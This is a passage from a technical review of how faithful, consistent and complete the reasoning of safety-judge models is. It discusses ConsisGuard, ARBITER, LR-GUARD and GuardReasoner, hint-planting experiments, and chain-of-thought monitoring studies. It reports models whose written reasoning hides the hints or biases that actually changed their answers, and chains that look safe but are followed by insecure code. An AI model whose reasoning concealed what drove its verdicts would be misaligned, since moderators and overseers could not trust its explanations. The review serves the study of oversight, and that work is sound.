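The more consistent judge was not always the more accurate one. DPO produced the most consistent judge, at 9.65 on prompts against 9.36 for ConsisGuard, but its F1 score was about a point lower. The two versions that each lack one part of the method are stronger evidence. Their consistency on prompts is almost equal, at 9.13 and 9.11, but their F1 scores differ by more than five points. On responses, the more consistent of the two is less accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that preference training improves consistency only on the surface and does less for the internal link between reasoning and verdict. But they measure that link with the vectors that ConsisGuard's training directly adjusts, which gives ConsisGuard an advantage.

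The high consistency scores are hard to reconcile with so many wrong verdicts, because a verdict that follows from a correct application of the policy must be correct under that policy. Either the evaluator passes some faulty traces or the benchmarks use a different standard, and both seem likely. A model that reads the trace may accept the judge's misreading of the content. And the people who built the ten benchmarks worked from their own definitions of harm, not from Wang and colleagues' constitution, so a judge could follow the constitution exactly and still be marked wrong.

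The averages could also conceal a minority of bad traces. A judge could average 9.4 because every trace scored 9 or 10, or because one in fifteen scored 1 and the rest scored 10, and it would be much riskier to rely on in the second case.

People could settle some of this by grading a sample of traces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may inherit the evaluator's biases and that broader human validation would strengthen them. Human validation is needed more because the scores also selected the training traces, so the student learned to write traces that the evaluator scores highly. The paper then uses the same kind of score to measure the student's consistency.

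The scores are still useful. Wang and colleagues grouped items by consistency and found lower F1 scores in the less consistent groups. This makes sense because reasoning and a verdict that contradict each other can't both be right. A low score is therefore a good reason to recheck a case, though a high score is a much weaker reason to trust it.

The ablations also suggest that grounding matters more than entailment for choosing training traces. When Wang and colleagues removed grounding from the filter, F1 on prompts fell by 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 when they removed entailment. The teacher already had the correct label, so it probably wrote few rationales that argued for the opposite one. It could more easily cite an irrelevant rule in support of the correct label.

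### Keeping good writing from excusing a wrong verdict

If well-written reasoning can accompany a wrong verdict, a developer who rewards both the reasoning and the verdict has to decide how to combine the two rewards. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has a model rate each reasoning trace from 1 to 5 and uses the rating to multiply the reward for the verdict.

The basic reward is 1.5 for a correct verdict that the judge would have got wrong without reasoning. The best reasoning raises this to 2.25 and the worst lowers it to 0.75, so the judge gains less from being right for bad reasons. The basic penalty is −0.75 for a verdict that is wrong with or without reasoning. Bad reasoning can increase the penalty to −1.125, but good reasoning can't reduce it. If the formula treated good and bad reasoning symmetrically, the best reasoning would halve the penalty, which would give the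 judge an incentive to write persuasive defences of its mistakes.

This seems a better design than adding the two scores, as ConsisGuard's filter does with grounding and entailment, because here a high score on one can't make up for failure on the other. It still relies on a model to judge whether the reasoning is good. Kazemi Rad and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and acknowledge that the model has its own biases about style and content.

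### How often do answers depart from the reasoning?

There are no counts from ConsisGuard, so the most concrete figures on contradictions are for general reasoning models, in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). *BEAVER* presents a method for measuring how likely a model is to give an unsafe answer. Most tests check a small sample of answers. BEAVER instead works through the possible answers from most to least likely, separately adding up the probability of those that pass a safety check and those that fail. At any point, these totals give an upper and a lower limit on the chance of a safe answer.

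Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to two models that reason before answering. They took ten adversarial prompts designed to draw out toxic text and ten designed to draw out insecure code, and sampled 50 chains of thought for each prompt. They then picked out the chains that looked safe. A toxicity chain counted as safe if a simple program classified its last three paragraphs as a decision to refuse. A code chain counted as safe if its last piece of code passed an automatic security check. They then measured the answers that could follow each chain.

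| Model | Task | Safe-looking chains, out of 500 | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Secure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Secure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

These percentages are shares of the safe-looking chains, not of all 500. A chain counts as "risky" if BEAVER has shown that the chance of a safe answer is below 90%. So the 49% means that after about half of the safe-looking chains, the model had more than a one-in-ten chance of writing insecure code, not that half the answers were insecure.

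The low figures for toxicity may understate the share of risky cases. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a small probability, and BEAVER often stopped before it had added up enough of them to reach a conclusion. For Qwen3, it showed that 9 of the 301 refusing chains led to risky answers and one led to safe answers, but it left the other 291 undecided, so the true share of risky cases could be well above 3%.

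The high figures for code, however, mostly seem to reflect omissions in the chain rather than contradictions between the chain and the answer. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the code in the chain stopped just before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then supplied that line. The chain passed the security check because its code was unfinished, so someone who read only the chain would have missed the danger.

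These rates come from only ten prompts per task, all of them adversarial, so they are weak evidence of how often a safety judge contradicts itself. But the method would suit judges well. When a judge can only answer "yes" or "no", a developer with access to the model's probabilities could read the chance of each verdict directly after the trace. If the judge correctly reasoned that the post about Tom Hale broke the rule and returned "not allowed", its log would show no problem, but the probabilities might show a 15% chance that the same reasoning would have ended in "allowed".

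## What does the reasoning leave out?

A judge's reasoning can describe a post accurately, apply the right rule and support the verdict, and still leave out something important. It might omit a relevant fact or rule, such as an exception in the policy, or something that influenced the verdict, such as the angry tone of the post about Dana Reed. Comparing the reasoning with the post and the policy can reveal a missing fact or rule, but finding a hidden influence takes an experiment.

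### A number with too many digits

The Social Security number in IBM's example has eleven digits instead of nine, but the judge's written reasoning omits the extra digits and includes the claim that there is "no ambiguity in the text".

The verdict may still be right. The user might have mistyped a real number, in which case the message exposes most of it. A cautious platform could also flag any number that a user offers as their own. But if the user made the number up, the message may contain no personal information, and the criterion doesn't cover invented numbers. A moderator who relied on the trace wouldn't know about this ambiguity.

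A checker needs some outside knowledge to notice this, since neither the message nor the criterion gives the format of a Social Security number.

Another trace on the same IBM page leaves out much less. The judge had to decide whether a short reference text supported an answer saying that Jonas Mekas first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat* on December 24, 1922. In the trace, the judge quotes the relevant sentences, gives the correct date in 1964, notes that the wrong date is Mekas's date of birth, and identifies the faulty phrase. The trace has labelled sections for the evidence, the rationale and the error, so a reader would notice if one were empty. The task is also easier, because the judge only has to compare one sentence with a short text.

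When a judge applies several rules, its reasoning can also omit a violation. Suppose the neighbourhood forum adds a rule against encouraging harassment. The post about Dana Reed now breaks two rules, since it gives her address and urges people to go and shout at her. If the reasoning mentions only the address, the verdict is still correct. But the person who wrote the post may delete the address, post again and be surprised when the judge blocks the new version.

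### Arguing both sides

The Social Security trace contains only reasons to flag the message. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) argue that training encourages such one-sided reasoning. Many judges, like ConsisGuard, learn from rationales that a larger model wrote to justify a given label.

The judge, ARBITER, has to write the strongest plausible case that the prompt is safe, then the strongest plausible case that it is unsafe, before it chooses a verdict. It compares the two in a short deliberation and states which is stronger. Finally, it gives the label and, if the label is "unsafe", lists the exact words in the prompt that support it.

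Islam and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, write its own training examples without access to the correct labels. The model wrote the two cases independently, and the researchers shuffled them before it wrote the deliberation. They then added the correct winner and label to each example and trained the same model on them.

Ordinary training averages the model's error over every token, so the one or two tokens of the label count for very little beside the reasoning. Islam and colleagues instead averaged the error within each part of the output and added the parts with different weights:

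L = 0.1 L_reasoning + 0.5 L_winner + L_label + L_phrases + 0.1 L_format + 0.2 L_alignment

Most of the terms measure error on the part of the output they name, and L_phrases covers the words cited from the prompt. The alignment term mainly rewards the model when its internal representation of the deliberation is similar to its representation of the case for the correct label.

ARBITER has three versions, each trained on a different dataset, and each was tested on all three datasets. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, ARBITER's F1 scores were 87.2%, 89.1% and 82.3%, compared with 83.1%, 89.0% and 74.8% for the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. This comparison gives ARBITER an advantage, because it uses a specialised version for each test, while GuardReasoner is one model trained on data from all three sources.

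The benefit of arguing both sides is smaller than these scores suggest. With ordinary training, judges that argued both sides scored lower than judges that gave no reasoning in eight of nine tests. With the new training formula, two-sided reasoning beat ordinary reasoning in all six tests on unfamiliar datasets, by 0.1 to 4.2 points, but lost in two of the three tests on familiar ones. Islam and colleagues didn't include a judge that used the new formula without reasoning, so much of ARBITER's advantage could come from the formula.

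Two annotators also read 200 of ARBITER's traces. In about 85% of them, each case supported its assigned side and the deliberation ended in a choice between them. The deliberation's conclusion matched the final label in about 85% of traces and the correct label in about 80%. The sample was half safe and half unsafe, and ARBITER's error rates on the whole benchmark imply that about 86% of its labels in such a sample would be right. So the labels were probably right more often than the deliberations meant to determine them. This may be because some training examples paired the correct label with a deliberation that favoured the wrong side.

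The annotators checked whether each case served its purpose, not whether it included every important fact. A case could hardly include them all, because ARBITER allows only 24 tokens for each case and 40 for the deliberation. That is at most 24 words per case, enough for one reason and perhaps a second. A judge with so little space might still miss the extra digits in the Social Security number, although it would at least have to look for a reason to call the message safe.

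Islam and colleagues kept these budgets fixed, so their results don't show how many omissions a longer trace would avoid. Longer traces would also slow the judge down. Even with these limits, ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a judge without reasoning.

### Deleting the evidence

Deleting the phrases that ARBITER cites is a simple test for hidden influences. If those phrases were all that made the prompt look unsafe, the judge should then classify it as safe.

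Islam and colleagues tried this on prompts that ARBITER had correctly labelled unsafe. Before the deletion, it gave "unsafe" an average probability of 0.99. After they deleted every cited phrase, the average fell to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. They measured the effect as

Comp = average of (p_before − p_after)

where p is the probability of "unsafe". This drop ranged from 0.44 to 0.81, so the cited phrases clearly mattered.

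In the worst case, ARBITER on average still leaned towards "unsafe" without any of the evidence it had cited. Other words in the prompt may have influenced it, or the gaps left by the deletions may have made the prompt look suspicious. Deleting uncited phrases of the same length would have helped to show how much of the drop in probability came from the deletion itself, but the published results don't include that comparison.

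The test also can't be applied to safe verdicts, because ARBITER's explanation for those is always "safe prompt". If ARBITER passes a dangerous prompt because the user claims to be a doctor, its explanation won't mention the claim.

### Planting a hint

Researchers have studied hidden influences more thoroughly in general reasoning models than in safety judges. In general reasoning models, they can plant an influence and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

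1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Read the trace from the second run and record whether it acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches from B to C and gives only chemical reasons for C in its trace, the trace probably leaves out what changed the answer. The third step matters because a trace need not mention a hint that had no effect.

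In 2025, Anthropic ran this experiment on two models. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and Young (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight models from nine families, ranging from seven billion to 685 billion parameters. Young used 498 questions: 300 from a test covering 57 academic subjects and 198 graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer.

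Across 41,832 runs, the five hints that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young classified these cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 read each trace and decided whether the answer depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched each trace for telltale words such as "professor", and three models voted on the traces where it found none.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
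|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

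A sixth hint moved the target answer to the first position. It added no text, and Young left it out of the comparison between hints.

Claude Sonnet 4 classified the models as acknowledging 69.7% of the hints overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. The higher figure doesn't show that the model had become more open, because Young used more explicit hints and a different classifier, and the model itself may have changed.

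The rate depends heavily on the classifier. For the professor hint, it is 97% by keyword search and 54% by Claude Sonnet 4. The keyword search counts a mention of the professor, while Sonnet looks for signs that the trace relies on the professor. Many traces probably mention the professor and then defend the same answer as if the model had reached it independently. The classifier can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by one method and seventh by the other, although Young says the ranking is stable across the two.

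Models that wrote longer reasoning did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the second-shortest traces, with a median of 951 tokens, and had the second-highest acknowledgement rate, at 84.9%. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and had an acknowledgement rate of only 56.9%. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer lowered one judge's token limit.

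The result for gpt-oss-120b is somewhat relevant to safety judges because OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from the gpt-oss models. In a rougher check based only on keywords, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. Young interprets gaps like this as suppression, which may be too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select one answer, and a single-letter answer doesn't include any explanation. But if the gap carries over to gpt-oss-safeguard, a platform that shows moderators only the short rationale from the final output will give them the less complete explanation.

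### Trying it on a safety judge

A developer could run this experiment on a safety judge by preparing pairs of posts that differ only in one cue, such as the name of a group, a dialect or the writer's claimed profession. They would run each post through the judge several times, keep the pairs where the cue reliably changed the verdict, and read the traces.

These traces are harder to interpret than those in the professor example, because a judge usually restates the post. If a post insults women, the trace will probably contain the word "women" whether or not the group affected the verdict. So the developer has to look for a statement that the cue was a reason for the verdict, and compare the two traces in each pair.

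Some cues should affect the verdict. For example, if a policy lets pharmacists ask about fatal doses, the judge's written reasoning should mention that the user claims to be a pharmacist. But if the policy tells the judge to ignore unverified claims, that claim shouldn't change the verdict.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) comes close to this experiment for group names. Wang and Song took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test for hate speech detectors, and filled in each one with seven different groups in turn. They then prompted four general models to classify the sentences for hate speech and explain their labels. All four scored well overall, with balanced accuracy above 95%.

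One of them, Hy4 Preview, missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women. That miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the other six groups on the same templates. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual. When the sentence had "trans people" instead, Hy4 described it as strong aversion to a group and labelled it hate speech. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, using text patterns to search for it.

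Each explanation is plausible by itself, and a moderator who saw only the one about women might accept it. The trace leaves out that the model applied a stricter test to women, and a reader can see this only by comparing the two explanations.

Some of the verdicts may be defensible, because the two versions of a threat might not mean quite the same thing. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. But this doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", and if the difference in wording was the reason for a verdict, it should have been in the explanation.

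Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants, whom the definition doesn't list, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanation for 13 new misses was that immigrants were not on the list. A developer could see from those explanations what to fix in the policy, whereas the explanations about women concealed the problem.

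For dialect, the closest study concerns slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems and four general models on 300 posts that members of the relevant communities had annotated. No system agreed reliably with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their justifications more than their decisions. But the posts differ in many ways besides dialect, so the study can't show which cue affected a model's decision. Three of the moderation systems, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, also give no written reasoning.

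Some indirect evidence about claimed profession comes from models that judge quality. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and explain the choice. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as "written by a human expert in the field", and then swapped them. When one text had the expert label and the other was labelled as coming from an "unknown source", swapping the labels changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first text by 18 percentage points. None of its explanations mentioned the labels.

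The acknowledgement rates in this study cover all explanations, including those where the label made no difference. A rate of zero is still clear evidence of omission, because the explanations for the changed verdicts didn't mention the label either. Other rates are harder to interpret. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels changed its choices by only three points. An explanation can therefore mention a cue with almost no overall effect, as well as omit one with a large effect.

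A model's explanations can leave out factors that strongly affect its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how much changing part of a question affects the answer, and compares this with how much influence the model's explanations attribute to that part. In one example from the BBQ stereotype test, the genders and social identities of the people in the question both had large effects on GPT-4o's answer, but its explanations never mentioned either as an influence.

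### Which omissions matter

No explanation could list everything a verdict depends on, which includes every word of the post, the wording of the instructions and billions of numbers inside the model. Someone could therefore object that these tests ask for too much, but an explanation can leave out most of these details without misleading anyone.

If the reader wants an argument, an omission matters when the missing fact or rule could change the verdict of someone applying the policy carefully. The extra digits in the Social Security number matter if the platform protects only real personal data, but not if its policy covers anything a user presents as a Social Security number. Omitting a second violation doesn't affect the verdict, but it matters to an author who wants to know what to fix.

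If the reader wants the trace to report how the judge reached its verdict, an omission matters when changing the omitted factor alone would change the verdict and the trace gives no reason to expect this. Leaving out the tone of the post about Dana Reed matters if the judge would have allowed a polite version with the same address. In the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, leaving out gender labels mostly didn't matter. No explanation mentioned the labels, but swapping them changed the models' choices by no more than six points in any test, with no consistent preference for men or women.

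Young cites work by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt a model to recheck its work and find a good reason for the new answer, and the trace might then record that reason accurately. Similarly, an expert label might lead a safety judge to read a post more carefully and find a good reason to allow it. A moderator could use that reason as an argument, whatever prompted it. But if the judge would have blocked the post without the label, the omission still matters to a developer who wants to predict the judge's verdicts.

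## Does the reasoning produce the verdict, or justify one already reached?

Like ConsisGuard, GuardReasoner and ThinkGuard learned to reason from traces written after the verdict was chosen. A judge trained this way may learn to do what its teacher did, and produce a verdict first and then a justification for it.

### How judges learn to explain

To train GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues started from datasets that had labels but no reasoning. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the user's prompt, the chatbot's response and the correct labels, and asked it to write the reasoning steps leading to those labels. They also told it to keep each step small and the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. This produced about 127,000 examples, most with three or four steps. GuardReasoner then learned to write the steps and the labels from the prompt and response alone.

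Wen and colleagues made ThinkGuard's critiques in much the same way, with two larger models as teachers. The prompt template in their paper is worded as an open question about whether the conversation is safe, but their description of the training set-up makes clear that the teachers had the correct labels.

| Judge | Who wrote the training traces | Did the writer have the correct label? | Where the judge puts its trace |
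|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | GPT-4o | Yes | Before the verdict |
| ThinkGuard | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | After the verdict |
| ConsisGuard | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Before the verdict |
| ARBITER | The model that became the judge | No, but the researchers added the label afterwards | Before the verdict |

An output from one of ThinkGuard's teacher models shows the model explaining a label it was given. In the labelled conversation, a user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the chatbot describes two ways. The teacher's reasoning starts from the label, which marks the conversation as unsafe under violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. It soon identifies fare evasion as a kind of theft, but has trouble justifying "violence" and eventually suggests that a fare dodger might resist when caught. The tidy explanation that follows says the chatbot's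 answer breaks several guidelines and could incite others. Someone who read only that explanation wouldn't know that the model had started from the label and looked for reasons to support it. Wen and colleagues print this as an example of an overlong output, not as a training example, but the task appears to be the same.

The student that imitates such explanations doesn't get the label. It has to predict the teacher's text from the first word on, and the teacher's first sentence may already lean towards the right answer. A student that guesses the label early can therefore predict the rest of the text better. Write *x* for the content, *y* for the label and *r* for the trace. A student that imitated its training data perfectly would write traces with probability

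P(r | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) × P_teacher(r | x, y)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Someone could produce exactly the same traces by guessing a label and then asking the teacher to defend it.

The formula describes only the text. The student could in principle produce the same text by working through the content. A trace can also be a good argument even if the teacher had the answer before writing it, just as readers learn a method from a textbook's worked solution although its writer already knew the answer. But such traces probably contain few examples of reasoning that starts toward one verdict and ends at the other, because a teacher that has the answer seldom needs to revise its verdict. A judge trained on them has little chance to learn how to correct a bad first impression.

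In GuardReasoner's second stage of training, Liu and colleagues had the judge produce several outputs for each training item and kept the items on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They then trained it to prefer a correct verdict and its trace over an incorrect verdict and its trace, with more weight on the items it usually got wrong. Because the judge wrote these traces without seeing the label, a trace that helped it reach the right verdict was more likely to be preferred. But they chose the preferred traces only by verdict, so if the judge guessed correctly and wrote a nonsensical trace, training would reinforce the nonsense too.

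### Explanations that come after the verdict

ThinkGuard writes its critique after its verdict, so the critique cannot have caused the verdict. Training on thousands of earlier critiques may still have changed how the model classifies, since the same weights produce both the verdict and the critique.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version that explains first and classifies second. With 15,000 training examples, it was 78.1% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the version that classifies first. If explanations of this kind helped much in reaching a verdict, one would expect explaining first to improve accuracy. The evidence is weak, though, because with 9,000 examples the version that explained first had a slightly higher F1 score.

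*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a judge, LR-GUARD, that separates the explanation from the verdict even further. It is a faster successor to ARBITER, which writes a case for each side and a deliberation before it decides. LR-GUARD gives its verdict without writing any of this. Instead, the researchers add 32 special tokens after the prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the deliberation. Training pushes the model's internal states at these tokens towards ARBITER's states when it writes the corresponding text. If someone asks for an explanation, a separate set of trained weights uses the stored states to generate the kind of text ARBITER would have written, and this text never feeds back into the verdict.

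The rebuilt text is close in meaning to ARBITER's, with average similarity between 0.83 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. An annotator compared 100 examples and found that all three parts kept their meaning in 72.

These figures measure how well LR-GUARD imitates ARBITER's text, not how well the text describes LR-GUARD. The two judges are different models, and when their verdicts differ, a perfect copy of ARBITER's deliberation would support a verdict that LR-GUARD didn't give. The annotator found that the rebuilt deliberation conflicted with LR-GUARD's verdict in 15 of the 100 cases.

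The training method may have contributed to this. When ARBITER got a training example wrong, Islam and colleagues stopped LR-GUARD from imitating ARBITER's verdict and the states behind its deliberation, but they don't mention doing the same for its written reasoning. On those examples, LR-GUARD may therefore have learned to give the right label while writing ARBITER's argument for the wrong one.

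The explanation could be unfaithful even if the two judges always agreed. ARBITER's trace may not reflect what determined ARBITER's verdict, in which case LR-GUARD would copy a misleading account. The weights that generate the explanation can also draw on the stored states for the whole prompt, so they could produce a plausible explanation from the prompt itself without using whatever the special tokens contributed to the verdict.

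Islam and colleagues tested whether the special tokens matter by replacing the hidden states at those tokens with states from another prompt of similar length. When the other prompt had the same correct label, the judge's confidence in that label rose on average, and when it had the opposite label, confidence generally fell. This is good evidence that the hidden states influence the verdict, but it isn't evidence about the written explanation, which played no part in the test. A simple extension would be to swap the states and then ask for an explanation. If the verdict changed but the explanation still supported the old one, the explanation would clearly not describe how the judge decided.

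### Running the judge again

GuardReasoner writes its reasoning trace before its verdict, so the trace could affect the verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) argues that it mostly doesn't. Na trained judges on the GuardReasoner data with and without the traces and found that the traces did not improve accuracy. Na then ran two tests of whether the verdict was already settled when the reasoning began.

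In the first test, the judge wrote its reasoning again several times for each input, and Na took the majority verdict. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs.

Na interprets this with a simple model in which the judge forms an implicit first verdict from the content, writes a trace to suit it, and then gives its final verdict. If the first and final verdicts differ with probability at most ε, the reasoning can correct a wrong first verdict at most that often. Na uses the 5.08% as a measurement of ε and concludes that the reasoning justifies the verdict and rarely revises it.

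But a sound reasoner would also reach the same verdict each time. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper ten times should get 408 every time, and this wouldn't show that they knew the answer beforehand. A judge that reads the post about Dana Reed, finds the address and checks the forum's rule should likewise return "not allowed" on every run. A low rate of change therefore fits both explanations, although a high rate would have suggested that the verdict varies with the trace.

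There is also a problem with the measurement. Na defines the first verdict as the most probable *y* given *x*. For a judge that writes its trace first, that probability is itself an average over traces:

P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(y | r, x)

A majority vote over many runs estimates this average. So the 5.08% is roughly how often one trace leads to a different verdict from most other traces. It doesn't measure how often reasoning changes a verdict formed without it. A judge could lean towards "safe" before reasoning, reason its way to "harmful" on every run, and score 0% on Na's test.

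A better way to measure ε would be to make the judge answer immediately and count how often its verdict differs when it reasons first. IBM's Granite Guardian models can be switched between these two modes, which would make this easy. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a model trained to work in both modes may approach the task differently in each.

A majority vote also hides some of the variation between runs. If a judge returned "harmful" in 70% of its runs on a borderline post, two single runs would disagree 42% of the time, but the majority of five runs would be "harmful" 84% of the time. Na doesn't report how many runs went into each vote. Liu and colleagues looked for training items on which repeated runs gave both right and wrong verdicts, and collected between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs of outputs, depending on the size of the judge. They used several versions of each judge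 and made the sampling fairly random, so this isn't comparable with Na's figure, but it suggests that single verdicts vary more than the 5% implies.

### Looking for the verdict inside the model

Na's second test uses the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that changes with each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Na trained a probe on the state late in the trace, when the judge is about to give its verdict, and then applied it earlier in the trace. The probe gave "harmful" a probability of about 0.67 both at an early token and at the verdict. Na concludes that the judge fixes its verdict before it writes the reasoning.

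Using one probe throughout made sense, since a new probe at each point might have picked up a different signal. The flat result suggests that whatever this probe detects at the end of the trace is already there near the beginning. But the probe may be responding to a dangerous subject or an angry tone rather than a verdict, since the judge has already read the content by then.

Prompts that sound dangerous but aren't would help to separate these possibilities. Islam and colleagues mention one from a standard test set, "How can I not bomb the test at school?" If the probe's score for "harmful" started high and fell after the judge wrote in its trace that "bomb" means "fail", the reasoning would seem to have helped produce the verdict. If the judge got the prompt right and the score was low from the first token, the trace probably wasn't needed.

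The figure of 0.67 is also rather low for a judge about to give its verdict, so the probe may read the verdict poorly. If the figure is an average, it could stay flat while the score rose for some posts and fell for others. Na gives no matching figures for harmless inputs, which would show whether the probe can distinguish them from harmful ones. The early token is already part of the trace, so the test misses the moment just before the reasoning starts.

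Even a perfect probe would only show that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied general reasoning models, not safety judges. In their main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers then fed each analysis back to the model and trained probes on its internal states. The probes could tell whether the analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. They scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But simple classifiers that saw only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected nothing beyond what the text said. Na's probe might likewise be detecting what is in the post.

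Li and colleagues went on to test whether the model uses the information. Their probe for identifying a vulnerability corresponds to a direction *d* in the space of internal states. They changed each state *h* to

h′ = h + (m − h·d) d

where *d* has length 1 and *m* is the average value of h·d over a separate set of cases. This sets the state's component along *d* to the average and leaves the rest alone. If the model relies on that component, its verdict about the code should sometimes change.

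Removing the component changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Removing each of five random directions instead changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. Two runs with no intervention gave identical text, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the changes. Removing the component also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 analyses that originally had one.

This is better evidence than a probe alone, but it isn't strong. The difference from the random directions fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases, because in the others their program couldn't extract a verdict from one or both outputs. The intervention was active both while the model read the code and while it wrote, so it could have changed the verdict either through the written reasoning or without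 it.

### Replacing the trace

A more direct test is to change the trace and leave everything else alone. The developer runs the judge on a post and saves the trace, *r*. They then put a trace that argues the other way, *r′*, in its place, and let the judge write only the verdict. With *S* for the policy, the effect of the trace is

effect = P("not allowed" | r, x, S) − P("not allowed" | r′, x, S)

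If the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.10, the verdict depends mostly on the trace, but if it falls only to 0.95, the verdict comes from the post and the trace has little effect on it.

The result depends on the replacement trace. For the post about Dana Reed, the developer could use "The post is a complaint about a barking dog, and the rule does not forbid complaints." A judge that now returned "allowed" would be following its trace even though the post still contained the address. That would support reading the trace as a report of how the judge reached its verdict, but the verdict would be wrong. A judge that returned "not allowed" might have reached its verdict before reasoning, or it might have detected that the trace left out the address. Because a judge should overrule a bad trace, an unchanged verdict isn't always a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

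Borderline posts avoid most of this problem, because one can honestly argue for either verdict. "You suck", for example, could be banter between friends or an insult at work. For such posts, the developer may not need to write the replacement trace. The pairs that Liu and colleagues collected for GuardReasoner's second stage already contain traces for the same item that led to opposite verdicts. These traces are also close to the judge's own style, which matters because a judge might ignore a trace simply because it is written in a different style.

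The developer should also delete any sentence that states the verdict. If the replacement ends with "so the post is allowed", the judge may just copy that line, and the result would not show whether the reasoning before it affected the verdict. A second replacement that rewords the original argument would show how much the verdict changes because of wording alone.

A large effect would show that the trace helps produce the verdict, but not that the trace is a complete report. Suppose the tone of the post about Dana Reed leads the judge to write a trace about her address instead. The verdict might then depend entirely on the trace, and replacing the trace would reverse it, but the trace would still omit the tone that prompted it. Detecting this requires an experiment that plants a hint or changes a single cue in the post.

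Neither Na nor Islam and colleagues replaced a judge's written trace. The closest test was LR-GUARD's swap of hidden states, which doesn't show whether written reasoning would have the same influence. Li and colleagues didn't replace the traces of their reasoning models either. They list the link from trace to answer as an assumption and suggest testing it by editing or shortening the trace.

Cases where a model's answer contradicts its reasoning give some indirect evidence. In the 2025 safety tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model that had reasoned its way to a refusal sometimes still had a real chance of giving an unsafe answer, so the reasoning didn't determine the answer. High consistency scores, like those for ConsisGuard, are no evidence that the reasoning came first, because a justification written to fit a verdict already reached would always agree with it.

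It is therefore plausible but unproven that judges like GuardReasoner reach a verdict first and then write reasoning to justify it. The case for this is probably strongest for easy posts, where a judge can recognise the violation immediately. The reasoning can affect the verdict most on borderline posts, where people also most want to know the judge's reasons.

### When a checker misreads the trace

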